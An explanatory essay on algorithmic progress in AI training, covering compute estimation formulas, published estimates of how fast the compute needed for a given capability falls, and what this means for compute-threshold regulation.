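# Algorithmic efficiency gains and the shrinking compute needed for dangerous AI capability

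## Training compute, and what it means to need less of it

An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Training sets those numbers, and it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The amount needed to reach any given level of ability has fallen year after year as developers have found better methods and assembled better data, a trend researchers usually call algorithmic progress. This makes AI cheaper and more widely available, which is welcome for most uses. But it also complicates safety policy, because laws and treaty proposals identify potentially dangerous AI projects by how much computation they use, and projects that need less are harder to find.

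Training a language model has two stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer runs the model forward to predict the next token, compares the prediction with the real one, and then works backward through the network to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error. It does this for trillions of tokens. Post-training then uses narrower material, such as example answers to imitate, human ratings, or problems whose solutions a program can check. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, and it doesn't change the parameters. Some recent models, called reasoning models, write out long reasoning before they answer, which moves part of the compute from training to inference.

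### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (Chip speed has a confusingly similar unit, FLOP per second.) For the most common kind of language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models, and its documentation page, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, explains where the six comes from. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, which adds four. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token, and for them P covers only the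 active ones.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, apply the formula to several small, unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 3.8×10⁹ × 3.3×10¹² ≈ 7.5×10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3×10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much.

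The second way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each, U the share of that peak the chips achieve, and L the length of the run in seconds. U is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other; Epoch AI puts U at 30 to 50% for large runs. The Commission's guidelines include the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5×10²³ FLOP.

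Solving the same equation for L gives the training time for a given cluster. One example is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The table assumes H100 chips at 40% utilisation and estimates power with Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which adds server and building overhead to each chip's 700 watts.

| H100 chips | Time to perform 5×10²⁶ FLOP | Power draw |
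|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 146 days | 138 MW |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 14 MW |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 1.4 MW |
| 8 (one server) | 5,000 years | 11 kW |

Training a model for forty years on a 1,000-chip cluster is impractical, but if better methods cut the compute requirement a thousandfold, the same cluster would finish in about fifteen days.

All these figures are less precise than their digits suggest. Companies often don't publish P, D or their chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1×10²⁵ and 1.0×10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range, based on Anthropic's remark that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". In Epoch AI's database, "confident" means within a factor of three either way, "likely" within a factor of ten and "speculative" within a factor of about thirty. The Commission expects companies, which have their own logs, to estimate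 their compute to within 30%.

By convention, the count also covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A group can skip most of those experiments if it copies a published recipe, but not if it has to work out the recipe itself.

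### Why regulators watch compute

A project on the scale of the table's top row is hard to hide. It needs a hundred thousand advanced chips, and few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most such chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. The chips then need a building, cooling and as much power as a town. Grok 4 was trained at a site in Memphis that runs on natural gas. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that the training emitted 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide, which at its assumed emissions rate implies over 300 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt, about the consumption of a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Such a project can leave traces in satellite images, utility data and customs records.

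Compute is also useful to regulators because a developer has to know roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. So the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and proposals for international agreements would add a register of large clusters and inspections of what they run.

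Both tools assume that dangerous ability takes a lot of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the means to restrain advanced AI, describes what happens as that assumption weakens. A developer using monitored clusters could train a catastrophically dangerous model while staying under the legal threshold, so the threshold would have to come down. A developer could also train one on an unmonitored cluster too small for anyone to have registered. In the extreme case, where a single consumer graphics card is enough, the paper predicts that compute-based governance would become infeasible.

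### The compute-equivalent gain

To measure how fast the compute requirement falls, we need a way to compare the efficiency of two methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this comparison precisely. If a new method B, using compute C/f(C), matches the performance that an old method A reaches with compute C on the same measure, then f is the compute-equivalent gain from A to B. "Method" covers everything except the amount of compute, including the design of the network, the procedure that updates the parameters, and the balance between model size and data.

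Suppose A scores 60 on a test after 10²⁴ training FLOP, and B gets the same score after 2.5×10²³. Then f(10²⁴) = 4. On a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation, A needs 29 days and B about a week.

The gain can vary with C. B might be four times as efficient as A for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP but only twice as efficient at 10²¹. Gundlach and colleagues call such a gain scale-dependent, and found that the switch from an older network design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced one. A claim that a new technique "saves 75% of compute" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the size of the run. In some cases f is undefined, because one of the methods stops improving before it reaches the target, however much compute it uses.

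Multiplying published savings together also tends to overstate progress. Gundlach and colleagues measured what each of four improvements made to the transformer since 2017 saved alone, and multiplying the results predicted a combined gain of 3.55 times. When they reverted all four together, the measured gain was 1.33 times. They compare reverting a single improvement to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car runs far worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit that engine, so the test exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed.

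In practice, researchers estimate f from a pair of curves. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes a clean version of this. They trained small models with the publicly known techniques of each year from 2019 to 2025, at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored every model on the same ten fairly easy tests. This gave a curve of score against compute for each year. They then picked a score that the 2019 techniques reached, found the smallest budget at which a later year's techniques reached it, and divided one budget by the other.

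### Effective compute and halving times

A developer can use an efficiency gain to reach the old result with less compute or to train a better model with the same amount. Effective compute describes the second use and equals the actual training compute multiplied by the gain. In the example above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with method B has an effective compute of 4×10²⁴ FLOP, meaning that it should do as well as method A would with four times the compute (if f is still 4 at that larger size). The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would make their effective compute grow about fifteenfold a year.

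When the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of r each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln r months. A threefold yearly fall means a halving about every 7.6 months. Small differences in r lead to very large differences in the compute needed after a few years, as the table shows for an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall | Halving time | Compute needed after three years |
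|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 1.3×10²³ FLOP |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 3.7×10²² FLOP |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 10²¹ FLOP |
| 50× | 2.1 months | 8×10¹⁸ FLOP |

In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of software progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

Similar halving times may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first two concern training, but the third concerns the price of running a finished model, which could fall for quite separate reasons. The third estimate is therefore not independent confirmation of the first two.

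### Why "algorithmic" is a loose name

The definition of f also covers improvements that aren't algorithms, such as better data. If a developer filters the junk out of its training text and the model reaches the same score after a quarter of the tokens, D in the formula falls by a factor of four, and so does C. Beren Millidge (2025) objected to the standard term on this ground in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He argued that forecasters call all AI progress not explained by growth in compute "algorithmic", and then picture clever mathematics when much of it is better text.

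Patel and Han's experiment supports him, at least for small runs. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text collection to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from 2019 model techniques to those of 2025 cut it by 3.7. They doubt that the ratio carries over to large models. A small model has little capacity and is hurt by poor text, while a large one can absorb a lot of it, and many of the model techniques exist to make very large runs possible. Their tests were also easy, and harder ones might reward different data.

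Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-2 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs do not seem different enough to explain a gain that large. The essay concludes that better data and scale-dependent gains must both have contributed, though even these may not account for the whole improvement. Millidge himself saw signs in 2025 that true algorithmic changes were starting to matter more, including a new procedure for updating parameters and the techniques that made reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) work for language models.

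The name matters to anyone worried about who benefits, because a better method may take skill to reproduce, while a group that downloads a better text collection gets most of the gain without having to understand why it works. The 2025 collection that Patel and Han used is public.

### Catching up and pushing ahead

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two different rates. The catch-up rate is how fast the least compute known to reach an ability falls after a model first reaches it. The basic method for measuring it is to fix a score, list the models that reach it by release date and estimated training compute, keep each new low in compute, and fit a line through the lows. The frontier rate is how much the largest training runs improve each year because of better methods. Measuring it depends on how well the methods of a few years ago would have done with today's compute. Nobody trained that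 model, so researchers estimate its performance by extending scaling laws, which are curves fitted to families of smaller models.

The two rates can differ a good deal. A follower knows the goal is reachable, can often read how the leader got there, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. A leader has none of this help and may need more compute for each further gain in ability than for the last.

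A secret project depends on the catch-up rate. Its compute is limited by how many chips it can get and run without anyone noticing, but it only needs a model past some fixed level of danger, even if the leading companies have better ones. Suppose a large company reaches that level in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP and the requirement then falls tenfold a year. By 2029 it would be 10²³ FLOP, which a thousand H100s could supply in about three days. If the leading companies' training runs grew fivefold a year, they would by then use more than 10²⁸ FLOP. The secret project would be far behind but would still have its dangerous model. Epoch AI has raised the same worry about biological weapons in an essay: shortly after the best models become good enough to help novices build them, novices might have enough compute to train such models themselves.

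The frontier rate matters to a secret project mainly when the dangerous ability lies beyond any existing model. If the project is the first to reach that ability, it has nobody to copy.

The word "known" in the definition of catch-up also needs careful reading, and I would not treat the public record as a direct forecast of what a hidden group could do.

The record for least training compute usually belongs to an expert laboratory with years of failed experiments behind it, and a hidden group would probably need more. But companies keep some of their best methods secret, so the true minimum may be lower than the public record, and a leak or theft could give such a group those methods.

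### Two hard cases

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. About a month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about as well and, by Epoch AI's estimate, took about a fifth of the training compute. The yearly rate implied by two such models is (C₁/C₂)^(1/t), where t is the time between them in years. With a ratio of 5 and a gap of one month, that gives 5¹², or about 244 million times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which tracks progress on a combined index of many tests, uses the pair as a warning about careless use of the method.

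The comparison shows that, at that level of ability, OpenAI's methods had a compute-equivalent gain of about 5 over xAI's. Converting that gain to a rate is misleading, because OpenAI surely did not discover a fivefold saving within that month. More likely, its methods had been better for some time, and xAI's run used far more compute than the minimum needed to reach that ability.

Annualizing over an interval of only one month raises the compute ratio between the two models to the twelfth power, including any estimation error. Epoch AI allows a factor of three for error even in its "confident" entries. If the two models had really used equal compute and the estimates were off by that factor, the formula would still give 3¹², or about 530,000 times a year. Grok 4's figure depends largely on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague, and GPT-5 relied heavily on post-training,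 for which outsiders have little compute data. If the same fivefold gap had opened over two years, the rate would be 2.2 times a year. A usable estimate needs a long interval, several models, and a starting point that was itself reasonably efficient.

Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises the different problem of whose compute to count. Epoch AI's essay cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of BERT's training compute. If only DistilBERT's own training run counts, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 33. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, so anyone starting from nothing would have to train both, using about 103% of the compute that went into BERT alone.

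The right count depends on who is training the model. A group that already has access to the teacher needs only the 3%, so distilled models belong in any estimate of the catch-up rate that is meant to describe what followers can do. They belong much less in the frontier rate, because distillation can bring smaller runs closer to the ability of the largest run so far, but if that run used 10²⁵ FLOP, it does not make the next 10²⁵ FLOP run more capable. Effective compute also loses its meaning here, since ability gained from a teacher does not have the same effect as training with more compute.

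Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company must count the compute it uses to generate private synthetic data as training compute, even for samples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. It need not count the compute used to train the parent model in a distillation, so a company that distils a small model from a very large one can report little training compute, however much the large one took to train.

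## How fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen

Published estimates of how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from about threefold to about sixtyfold, and *The Closing Window* cites that whole range. Most of the low estimates come from studies of pre-training that stop in 2023. The high ones come from tracking the models since then that needed the least training compute to reach each level of capability. These high estimates are closer to what a group trying to catch up would care about, but they are based on much less data.

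### Early estimates

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how little compute newer image-recognition networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that set off much of the modern interest in AI. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, halving roughly every 15 months.

Epoch AI later fitted a statistical model to a hundred vision systems and estimated a faster rate, with better algorithms equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. The 95% interval was 4 to 25 months, which includes the slower AlexNet figure.

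The best-known estimate for language models, published in 2024 by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and considers only pre-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools several estimates of efficiency progress, reports their finding that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4, which people usually round to "3× a year". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on this estimate when it puts the yearly gain at two- to sixfold.

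Ho later recalculated the interval on updated data for his essay at Epoch AI and got a much wider 95% range, 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, around the same central figure. So even the "3× a year" study is compatible with much faster progress, and it left out improvements in post-training.

### Following the cheapest model at each score

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures the catch-up rate directly by fitting lines through the record lows in compute for models released from 2023 to 2025. Aaron Scher did the analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

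Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, keeping only those that Epoch AI rates "confident" or "likely". He measured capability with the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, which at that time averaged ten tests. He set a threshold at every fifth point of the index and fitted a separate line for each threshold.

| Index score | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
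|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 6× |

The median of all the slopes is 16-fold a year, or a halving every 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of 57-fold, rounded to "60×" in the title, which gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted and none to those above 45. His overall guess for the following year was lower, about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

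The 57-fold figure depends heavily on the row for the 45-point threshold. Without that row, and with Scher's other weights unchanged, the mean falls to about 25-fold. xAI's Grok 3 set the row's starting point in February 2025, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less compute. As with Grok 4 and GPT-5, the difference doesn't reflect a large saving discovered in a week.

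The row for a score of 20 has the longest record, 28 months, and the most record-setting models, and its figure is only 9-fold. It starts from OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 21.5 and was probably the first model to pass 20. The rows for scores of 5, 10 and 15 also start from GPT-4, but it is a poor starting point for them because weaker models trained with less compute had probably already reached some of those scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3, but Scher couldn't include it because it has no compute estimate. Starting from an unnecessarily large model makes the later fall in compute look steeper.

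### Two Qwen models

Scher checked his trend against two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released about seven and a half months apart. The older one, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. With 10% added for post-training, its compute was

1.1 × 6 × 7.2×10¹⁰ × 1.8×10¹³ ≈ 8.6×10²⁴ FLOP.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Scher estimated that training it took 7.8×10²³ FLOP, one-eleventh of the older model's compute, and it did better on the tests he compared. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 57-fold a year, an elevenfold saving should take 7.1 months. It should take a little over ten months at 16-fold a year, and more than two years at 3-fold.

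One pair of models can't establish a trend, and Scher chose these two partly because both were trained with close to the least compute known for their ability. The newer model also reasons at length before answering, which the older one doesn't do, so Scher also compared versions of the two without post-training on a different set of tests and found their results very close. The elevenfold saving in training compute therefore doesn't seem to come only from the reasoning.

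The newer model costs more to use. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, while the older one wrote 8.5 million. Scher estimated that the tests cost $38 to run on the newer model, about 11 times the $3.40 for the older one.

### Separating compute from everything else

The other approach is to fit an equation relating ability to compute and date across many models, then calculate the rate from the fitted numbers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues first put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Each model gets an ability C and each test a difficulty D. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of C − D that equals 50% when C = D. This lets us compare models that never took the same tests. GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

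They then assume that ability depends on training compute F like this:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability C rises with each unit increase in the natural log of compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute and little else. Ho and colleagues used three such groups from Meta, the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

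The estimate depends heavily on k. Using the k from one family at a time gives 5-fold for Llama, 4-fold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1, and the intervals together range from 1-fold to 50-fold. A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If extra compute helps little, growth in compute explains less of the observed improvement, so b must have risen faster, and each unit of b is also worth more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

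They also tried other choices:

- Following the models with the best b at each date, and not the most capable ones, gave 9-fold a year.
- Including distilled models gave about 5-fold.
- Estimating k from all models together gave 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold, depending on which models they followed. This is biased downward. Later models have both more compute and better methods, so the slope credits compute with some of what the methods achieved.
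- A regression on compute and release date together gave 20-fold, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40. Since compute and date rise together, the regression has trouble telling them apart.
- Lines through the cheapest models at each ability level, which is Scher's method, gave anything from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median around 10.

Ho and colleagues trusted the 6-fold estimate more than the last of these. Scher thought the last estimate deserved more trust, because their main method gets k from only twelve models and the line-drawing method uses more models.

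A developer of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, has run further regressions on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the continuously updated version of the same scale. Using all models with compute estimates, the regression showed that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 20-fold a year, and excluding distilled models changed this little. Including only models that were the most compute-efficient of their time gave about 30-fold, but applying both restrictions gave about 8-fold. None of these choices is obviously right, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of almost four.

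*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take people. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, the logarithm of this length rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at about the same slope in both. The resulting estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given task length falls about 3.5-fold a year. Ho's essay lists a 95% interval of 2-fold to 40-fold for this estimate.

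### Shared progress and company know-how

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated efficiency gains shared across developers from those specific to one developer or model. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, for 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression attributes each score to training compute, release period and developer, and the rest to the individual model.

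The gain shared by all developers was 7.5-fold over the whole window. The first and last release periods are centred a little over a year and a half apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the old pre-training figure. In the regression, all of this gain came before July 2024, with none in the following nine months. Among the ten major developers alone, the shared gain was only about 2.2-fold, and the data are consistent with no gain at all.

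The least compute needed to reach a given score fell much faster. In early 2023 the least that reached a score of 15% (after a correction for guessing) was 10²³·¹ FLOP, for Google's Flan-UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a 50-fold fall. Including small developers, the fall was about 8,000-fold. Even if these falls took the full 26 months to the end of the data, they average about 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

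Mertens and colleagues attribute the 50-fold fall about equally to shared progress and to company-specific know-how. But Nvidia made Minitron by pruning and distilling a larger model. By the 6 × P × D formula, the compute counted for Minitron would train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens, so the count must leave out the larger model's training. The 50-fold fall is therefore the compute saving available to someone who already has a strong model.

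Mertens and colleagues' compute figures for the largest models are also doubtful. They put GPT-4.5 at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, about eight times what Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, the largest training run in its records. They took their estimates for big proprietary models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, but their main results held up when they removed those estimates.

### The estimates together

The table shows how much the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. The yearly rates for the study by Mertens and colleagues are converted from the study's totals.

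| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012 to 2019 | Cheapest network matching AlexNet | 1.7× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | Statistical model, pre-training only | about 3× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Statistical model on task length | 3.5× |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | Regression on 809 models | about 3.5× |
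| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | Statistical model | 6× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | Cheapest models at each ability | 10× |
| AI Futures Model developer | Regressions on Epoch AI's index | 8× to 30× |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each score | 16× median, 57× weighted mean |
| Mertens and colleagues, cheapest models | Fall at a 15% score | at least 6× or 60× |

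Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year is meant to include post-training, which most of these studies capture badly. He writes that this guess could change from day to day. As a rough check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, an older and easier exam than MMLU-Pro. That gap implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

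There is no more recent consensus figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard lists software efficiency as a source of AI progress, but it gives growth rates for training compute, chip sales and chip performance per dollar and none for software. Its *AI software progress* listing, which runs to September 2026, includes no study of the rate newer than Ho's February essay.

### Outliers, and what Shah withdrew

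Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, criticised Scher's result soon after it came out. He argued that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving it. Their developers, he said, were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next few models would look like huge improvements by comparison. He expected that without the two, Scher would get about the same rate as earlier work. He also suggested reporting separate rates for catching up to models like these and for catching up to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

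When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his claim had been incorrect, though he still thought the change was significant for so few data points and said he preferred the median. He also agreed that 3-fold is too low for the catch-up rate.

His other objection stands. Even when Scher used only the "confident" compute estimates, the rates for different scores ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, and adding models with less certain estimates, such as Grok 4, produced rates in the quadrillions. Because the method gives such different answers at neighbouring scores, its result for any one score isn't very informative. Scher replied that he had never put much trust in the exact number, and that even the lower results were mostly above the 3-fold a year he used to believe.

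Tracking the model that reaches a given capability with the least compute makes the trend sensitive to data errors, because an estimate that is too low can set a false record, while one that is too high usually has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis put the decline at about 200-fold a year, partly because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for two small models.

Training more models per year will also produce new lows in the compute needed for a given capability, even if nobody's methods improve, because more attempts make an unusually efficient model more likely. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. A hidden group could copy an unusually efficient model if its recipe were public, but it couldn't count on its own models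 turning out as well.

Missing models can bias the estimates in either direction. OpenAI's o1 has no good public compute estimate, but it probably reached a score of 45 before Grok 3 and may have used less compute. Including it at the start would make the line less steep. But Shah expected the lack of data on closed models to make the estimates too low overall, since the companies that build them may hold some of the true records.

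### Bias in the statistical models

Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025 that the equations assume every lab has equally good methods at any given time. If labs that use more compute also tend to have better or worse methods, the equations will give wrong estimates of how much compute contributes to capability, and therefore of how fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen.

Suppose that ten times more compute adds 10 points to a score. Over one year compute grows fivefold, which adds 7 points, and scores rise by 17. The other 10 points came from better methods, so the true efficiency gain is tenfold. Suppose also that labs with more compute have better methods, worth 3 points for each tenfold difference in compute. In a comparison of labs within that year, ten times more compute then seems to add 13 points. Compute growth seems to account for 9 of the 17 points, and the estimated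 gain is about fourfold. If labs with more compute instead have worse methods, by 3 points for each tenfold difference, ten times more compute seems to add 7 points and the estimated gain is about 54-fold.

These cases differ only in which labs had the better methods. Ho wrote that Whitfill's criticism was potentially devastating to his 2024 paper, and that the growth rates could be up to nine times slower than he had estimated. They could equally be faster than his estimate.

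The equations also don't account for algorithmic gains that vary with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the approach to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. It rejects the usual model as misspecified because past algorithmic gains have mostly favoured large runs. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the *Rosetta Stone* work but didn't have the data to test it.

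### Compute that nobody counted

Nearly all these studies count pre-training compute and little else, because companies publish almost nothing about the rest. The omission probably matters little for models up to 2024. Scher guesses that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he used. It matters more for recent reasoning models. If a developer uses a lot of compute for post-training and the estimate leaves that out, the estimate is too low, and the compute requirement seems to fall faster than it did.

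The 3-fold figure understates overall progress because it comes from studies that cover only pre-training and so leaves out gains from post-training. Ho lists an estimate that the first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic once gave a rate of 3-fold a year for post-training alone, but called it informal and didn't explain it.

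Scher and Shah disagreed about whether to count the compute spent on answering questions. Scher thought it matters little for catastrophic risk, because most tasks are cheap for a determined attacker. He pointed to a study in which each successful software exploit by a language model cost about $24. Shah thought that models are still far from dangerous at the tasks they can do cheaply today, and that running them at the edge of their abilities costs enough to matter. The disagreement also matters for monitoring, because a model that takes little compute to train but needs a warehouse of chips to do anything dangerous would still be fairly easy to find.

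### Training for the test

Some of the measured progress may come from models getting better at the tests in particular. Developers want good scores and can train on similar questions, and over time the test questions themselves leak into training data. Shah thought both would make later models look better than they are. Ho thinks this should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because the models generalise to some extent.

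The Artificial Analysis index has a related problem. It relies heavily on recent tests that require tool use, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. GPT-4 scores low partly for that reason, so a small newer model can match its score without matching its other abilities. Scher's defence was that people now want AI for different things, which the newer tests measure better. But the fall in compute needed to reach a given average score on ten general tests may be a poor guide to a specific danger, such as help with a biological weapon.

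Some evidence points to slower progress. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six tests to estimate the scores that strong models reach at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted curves to earlier generations of models and checked them against later ones. The old curves still held on four of the six tests, with an error below 2%, and the score attainable at a given level of compute kept rising only in mathematical reasoning.

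If the compute needed for a given score were falling 16-fold a year everywhere, those curves should have gone out of date quickly. Both results can be true because Zhang and colleagues describe what strong models typically achieve, while Scher describes the known model that needs the least compute. Scores near the top of a test also have little room to rise. Still, the result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the fastest rates apply to a few exceptional models and some skills, such as mathematics, more than to the field as a whole.

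Ho's figure of about 10-fold a year seems a reasonable working estimate for a group trying to reach a level others have already passed, and several methods give similar figures. The usual 3-fold figure is probably too low for such a group because it leaves out post-training and mostly describes shared progress. The 60-fold figure depends too much on one threshold. A rate of 30-fold is possible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the methods most sensitive to outliers.

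### What falling prices add

The price of using AI has also dropped quickly, and unlike training compute, prices are public. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. But these declines reflect cheaper chips and competition that lowers profit margins, as well as better algorithms. The price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens an answer takes.

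Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these effects in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They measured the cost of running a whole test and found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. They then looked only at open models, where competition between hosts should keep margins low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure as 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

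*Efficiency vs Capability* treats the match with the 3-fold pre-training rate as agreement between two kinds of measurement, but prices could fall while the training compute for a given level of ability rose. A developer can train a small model for much longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost, which makes every answer cheaper. The paper cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute gives about a tenfold saving on inference. The reverse happened with the Qwen pair, where training compute fell elevenfold while the cost of running the tests rose.

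*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a 6-month halving time beside the price figure. It comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4-fold a year. The guess is informal, but Amodei can see his company's unpublished results. Scher took the price data as a small reason to lower his own estimate.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

At the end of 2025, Scher and Shah each predicted the least compute that would have been used to train any model scoring at least 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by 29 September 2026. Their baseline was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025. It had scored 65.9, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP.

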